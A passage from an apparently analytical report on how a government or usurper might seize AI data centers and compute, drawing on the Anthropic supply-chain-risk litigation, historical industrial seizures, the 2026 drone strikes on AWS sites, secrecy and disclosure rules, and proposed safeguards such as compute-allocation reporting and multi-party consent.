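The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on the designation under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing its reluctance to manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson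 dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Both rulings can stand, since they concern different laws. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it may not bar its contractors from selling computing power to Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal of the California injunction was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S.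 Department of War*.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes a serious argument for the government's side. It accepts that courts should review national security decisions, but says a supplier whose products are built into military systems shouldn't keep a private veto over lawful operations. CCIA, a technology trade association, raises the opposite concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that far more conduct now counts as a supply chain risk and contractors can't tell where the limit is.

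The dispute is only a limited test of a seizure, because Hegseth wanted different terms of use and did not try to take possession of Anthropic's compute. It still gives an idea of each side's speed. The government went from threat to designation in three days, and Anthropic needed another four weeks to get an injunction.

### Whether few owners make a seizure cheaper

A usurper who faces fewer owners has fewer people to win over and fewer who might warn the others. The contractor ban supports this, since it could have put most of Anthropic's compute at risk through two suppliers, and so does AT&T's single contract. The railroads are evidence against it, because a government with clear legal authority and a generous offer took hundreds of firms as easily as one. Concentration probably matters most to a ruler who lacks that authority and must win over each owner separately.

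Large firms can also challenge a seizure in court, and a concentrated industry may do this better than a scattered one. The steel companies' lawyers went to a judge within hours. A hundred small cloud companies might take weeks to organize, and some could not afford the case. But this defense works only if the courts function and the ruler obeys them. It is also weaker if Congress has approved the seizure, as it had in 1917 and 1918.

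Even with working courts, many firms may prefer not to sue. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth's threat did not have to hold up in court as long as companies found it credible. Other leading AI developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. A cloud company with billions of dollars in government contracts might also accept the government's terms. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

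Skilled staff can also obstruct a seizure by refusing to cooperate, and this depends much less on judges. In 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied a wartime seizure. When the Army took over company properties in seven cities that December, it struggled to run them because many managers would not cooperate. In May 1946 Truman seized the railroads to prevent a strike, but the workers struck anyway. He asked Congress for power to draft them into the Army, and the strike ended as he was speaking. Staff can therefore defeat a seizure even after the government has formally taken control, but a government willing to use force can often break their resistance.

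It is hard to say how well this would apply to data centers. About 600,000 steelworkers went on strike in 1952, while a large AI campus may need only a few hundred people to run it, so a ruler would have fewer people to coerce. But the engineers who keep a huge cluster working are hard to replace, and some of them have shown that they care about these disputes. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts. Still, refusing to work would do little to stop someone who only wants the chips turned off, and it will matter less if AI systems learn to do the engineers' work.

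A ruler might also hold back for fear of wrecking the economy. Besides running AI chips, Google, Microsoft and Amazon provide ordinary cloud services to banks, hospitals and much of the government. The Nexperia case gives this some support, since the Dutch minister suspended his order without a court forcing him to, after a dispute over cheap components had begun to stop car production. But he answered to voters and allies, and someone seeking permanent power might accept a deep recession. A careful ruler could also limit the damage by leaving ordinary servers alone and taking AI capacity gradually through priority orders.

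Of the three defenses, only litigation requires courts, but the other two are weaker without them. An engineer who refuses an order is safer when a judge can block a dismissal or an arrest, and a ruler who can lose an election has more to fear from a recession. People can also learn from court rulings whom to obey. The steel company presidents ran their mills for Truman while the law was in doubt. If he had tried to keep the mills after the final ruling against him, they would have had good grounds to stop. Without that ruling, each of them would have had to decide alone whether the order was lawful, without knowing whether the others would refuse too.

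## Would a seizure be noticed, and by whom?

People can refuse to cooperate with a seizure only if they know it is happening. Soldiers at a data center would be easy to notice, and customers might notice an outage within minutes. A secret order to a cloud company could stay hidden for years, and pressure on a director may leave no public trace.

How much a delay matters depends on what the ruler needs the time for. If a frontier training run takes 90 days, judges or legislators who hear of the seizure in the first week could still stop it, but a company report four months later would come too late. A ruler who already has a finished model and only wants chips to run it on needs far less time.

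### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The best recent evidence on how physical disruption becomes public comes from Iran's drone strikes on data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. At the start of March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, by striking close to it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Iran damaged the sites but never seized control of them.

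AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that the others can keep running if one fails. The UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one, which was more than many customers' backup plans allowed for. AWS's public account changed slowly:

| Time since the first strike | What AWS told the public |
|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | It was investigating problems with its UAE services |
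| About 50 minutes | One zone had a "localized power issue" |
| About 5 hours | "Objects" had struck a data center and started a fire |
| Almost 36 hours | Drones had hit two sites in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain |
| 2 months | Recovery would take several months |
| 6½ months | It could not restore one UAE zone or the Bahrain region, and was replacing the equipment |

The first two entries come from the copy of AWS's notices in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), and the time of the confirmation comes from w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Recovery took a long time partly because of further attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, Iran struck the Bahrain region again some weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April.

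Many people noticed the outage independently of AWS. Snowflake, a data company that rents from AWS, dated the start of its problems to 12:25 UTC on March 1, before AWS had posted anything. The software company Red Hat posted a notice that afternoon. Three large UAE banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing app Careem also reported disruption. Christian (2026) adds in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that some banks, hospitals and public agencies could not legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait for the outage to end.

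However, only AWS could describe the damage inside the buildings. Reporters connected the outage with the Iranian strikes, but Amazon would not confirm the link and referred 404 Media to its status page. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) records that, less than three days after the first strike, AWS began sending updates only to affected customers. Public signs of an outage also fade when customers move elsewhere. In September, the database company MongoDB marked its notice about the two regions "resolved" to tidy its status page, while explaining in the same post, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that the problem was continuing.

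An occupation could be harder for customers to detect than these strikes were. Occupiers who wanted to use the chips would try to keep them running, and a frontier campus often has only one or two tenants, rather than hosting a country's banks. If soldiers took Stargate Abilene, OpenAI would know at once, but it could move its users to other sites, and they might notice only slower answers. In a war, people could also mistake an unexplained outage for battle damage or a power failure for a day or two.

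Other witnesses, such as workers and local officials, would be harder to avoid. A large campus has hundreds of workers, who would tell their families why they couldn't get in. Local officials would probably know too. In the UAE, the fire department shut off the power supply and the backup generators at the first site, and AWS needed permission to turn them back on, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Power Outage in Middle East Triggers Major Disruption to EC2* (2026). A ruler might briefly conceal the occupation of one campus, but not of the hundred or so campuses that hold half of the world's compute.

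### Orders that a company may not discuss

A legal order can leave the same staff running the same machines. If the owner challenges it in court, the case normally appears on the public docket within hours or days. The steel seizure and the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic both came before judges quickly this way. If the owner complies, there may be no case to list. Judges can also seal the files when there is a case.

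Such an order can stay secret for years. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court required a few large American phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their customers' call records in bulk, and forbade them to say so. The program affected most of the country but stayed secret until June 2013, when newspapers published one of the orders, leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. That August a judge of the court noted that no company receiving such an order had ever challenged it.

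Copying phone records took nothing away from customers, whereas giving chips to a new user makes them unavailable to anyone else. But a run on the likely scale of this year's largest needs less than 6 percent of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. If Google's fleet has since grown 2.5-fold, it has added enough for such a run roughly every two weeks. The government could therefore order Google to give it newly installed chips without taking any from existing customers. Customers would wait longer for extra capacity, but it is already scarce, so the delay would hardly surprise them. Taking half of the fleet would be much more obvious, because Google would have to cut off cloud customers, its own researchers or the systems behind its advertising.

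Secrecy rules can also keep an order out of a company's public filings. *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars reports to the securities regulator from including information that a US agency has classified under an executive order. A parallel rule in the Code requires a company selling securities to submit such material to the agency before filing and obtain a written statement from it. A journalist's request for the order would probably fail too, because agencies can withhold classified records from freedom of information requests.

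These rules give a president much of the control over what the public learns, because the power to classify rests mainly with the executive branch. However, Elsea (2004) points out that no court has denied Congress the authority to legislate on classification. *Exemption 1*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that the exemption for classified records covers only those that an agency has *properly* classified, and President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking. But somebody has to suspect that a document exists before a judge can review its classification.

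### What listed companies must report

A formal takeover of a listed American company would become public quickly. Such companies must report a change in control, or the arrival or departure of a director or top executive, in a public filing called Form 8-K. The deadline is usually four business days, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023). If a 90-day training run began at the takeover, most of it would remain when the filing was due.

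The deadline applies only to formal events, not to influence. If a director stays on the board but votes differently because of a threat, the company has no change to report. It must report major new contracts, but according to the SEC (2017), the US securities regulator, this covers agreements outside the ordinary course of business, and renting out chips is a cloud company's ordinary business. A contract on which the company substantially depends would count anyway, but few leases are that important to Google or Microsoft. Privately held companies don't file these reports unless they have sold securities to the public.

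A company normally has to report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, but the attorney general can delay the report if publishing it would endanger national security or public safety. If the seizure involved hacking, an official who was part of the plot could misuse that power.

Regular financial reports may reveal more about a hidden deal, since they show unusual revenue, spending or dependence on one customer. But a large company has 40 days after a quarter ends to file its report, so a deal made in early January might first show up around May 10. In May 2026, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead. If the 40-day deadline stayed the same, the deal might not appear until about August 9. Companies would still have to file Form 8-K, as Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues (2026) note, so the change would mainly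 delay evidence of transfers that look like ordinary business.

### Electricity and satellite images

A grid operator could tell from electricity demand that a campus had shut down, but not that someone else had taken control of it. If Amazon's New Carlisle campus shut down at full load, demand would fall by more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the operator would see the drop immediately. If the same chips started working for someone else, they would draw about as much power as before. An engineer might be able to tell training from serving users, because chips in a training run pause together to exchange results, which makes demand swing. The engineer could not tell from the swings whose model the chips were training. Utilities also tend to keep each customer's consumption confidential.

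Satellite images also can't show who controls a site. Analysts can use them to estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, and Epoch AI sometimes adds thermal images from drones to find out whether a site is running. But Epoch says that images can leave it unclear who owns the chips and who uses them, and that the arrangement between a developer and a cloud company at any given site is often secret.

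Images are better at exposing false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, with its builder's announcements. The builder declared the steel structures complete on April 21, 2025, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still only nearing completion in August. At the first Colossus campus in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and 12 were visible that October.

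A change of control involves no new building, so satellite images would show little of it. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to tracking a site once it is running. Parked vehicles show only that staff are probably there. Recent high-resolution images cost money and are harder to get than old ones, while each pixel in the free European images covers ten meters, roughly the length of a truck. A satellite might photograph a military convoy at a gate if it passed over on the right day, but it could not detect a seizure carried out through a phone call to a chief executive.

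### Whether a few large owners are easier to watch

When fewer companies own the compute, a ruler has fewer to coerce, but they are also easier to watch. A reporter who covers Google, Microsoft and Amazon is watching the owners of about half of the world's AI compute. Hardly anyone follows the dozens of small cloud companies that own much of the rest, so one of them could change hands with little notice outside the industry.

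The number of people who know about a transfer probably matters more than the number of firms. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that nobody talks is then 74 percent with 30 people (0.99^30) and 5 percent with 300. A secret order might need only a few executives, lawyers and engineers at three firms, whereas occupying a hundred sites would involve thousands of people. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a shared fear of prison would keep more of them silent, and one person who spoke out safely could encourage others.

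The fame of the largest AI companies would help protect them from a seizure only if people objected to what they saw. President Wilson took control of the railroads by public proclamation, so nobody had to uncover the seizure. After a cyberattack, a war or a serious AI accident, a ruler could likewise announce that the government must take charge of these companies. Some version of that claim might be justified, which would make it harder for the public to judge. Observers would have to ask what the order permits, who can review it and when it ends.

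Prominence is also less useful where the press and courts are already weak, because people there struggle to learn whether anyone else would resist. Some of the companies also run the platforms where people would discuss a seizure: Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and X now belongs to SpaceX. A ruler who seized those firms for their chips would gain influence over what many people saw about the seizure.

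### Safeguards against a quiet transfer

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers share information about how they use compute, and its summary also calls for more government oversight. A stronger rule would require compute owners to publish any allocation large enough for a frontier training run. Owners would have to count accounts under common control together, or a user could split one large request into several small ones. If each month's report came out two weeks after the month ended, the public would learn of a new allocation within about 45 days, or by the midpoint of a 90-day run.

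Companies would object that disclosing compute allocations could let competitors work out when a new model was coming, and officials would object that it could show foreign governments when the military had started a large project. Publishing company totals without naming sites, or sending the details to a regulator in confidence, would protect some of this information. But a confidential register would give a hostile government a list of whom to pressure, and an exemption for classified work would leave out the allocations that matter most if the government itself is seizing compute.

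Requiring the government to notify a legislature could close part of that gap. US law already requires a president to report covert actions to the congressional intelligence committees, or in extraordinary cases to only eight congressional leaders. A similar rule could require notice within a few days whenever the government takes or redirects a large amount of compute. Intelligence officials would worry about leaks, and companies would worry that lawmakers might reveal the companies' plans or delay ordinary government contracts.

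Notice can also fail because the people who receive it can't act on it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned in a briefing about a secret NSA surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or lawyers, and kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public learned of the program from a newspaper more than two years later. A useful notice rule would therefore let members of both parties consult cleared experts and force a vote.

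Staff are the most likely to notice a transfer that leaves the machines running, so protecting whistleblowers may be the most effective measure against secret orders and quiet pressure. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The law defines those risks by deaths, injuries and damage, so an engineer who saw chips going to an unexplained customer might not be protected, and an engineer at a cloud company that trains no frontier models probably wouldn't be.

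Employers fear that broader protection would shelter people who leak trade secrets or report things they have misunderstood. Security agencies fear that a foreign spy could claim the same protection. A channel to cleared investigators would address much of both concerns, provided at least one such channel is outside the executive branch. Otherwise, a president who seized the compute could also control the office receiving complaints.

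The last safeguard is to require several parties' consent before a large block of compute changes users. The signatories might be the owner's independent directors, the tenant losing the chips and an outside regulator. If m of n signatories have to agree, a ruler must capture m of them to force a transfer, and n − m + 1 to block a legitimate one. If there are five signatories and all must agree, the ruler must capture all five to force a transfer but only one to block it. If any three of the five are enough, the ruler must capture three to do either.

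Each signatory is also a possible witness, which would make a seizure easier to detect. The main security objection is that more people would know about sensitive work. Companies would dislike the delay, and a tenant with a veto could demand money for its signature. An emergency exception would allow fast action, but a usurper would be sure to invoke it, so it should lapse within days unless the signatories approve. The rule adds little if all the signatories answer to the same government.

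Apart from the four-day filing deadline, the delays below are rough judgments.

| Route | First visible sign | Likely observer | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed occupation | Staff locked out, or an outage | Workers, local officials, customers | Minutes to hours; perhaps a day or two to confirm the cause |
| Public legal order | An announcement or a lawsuit | Company lawyers, journalists | Hours to days |
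| Secret legal order | A leak, or an unexplained shortage of new capacity | Staff, tenants | Months to years |
| Formal change of control at a listed firm | A Form 8-K | Investors, journalists | Up to four business days |
| Pressure on a board or chief executive | A resignation or an odd contract | Staff, fellow directors, financial analysts | Months, or never |
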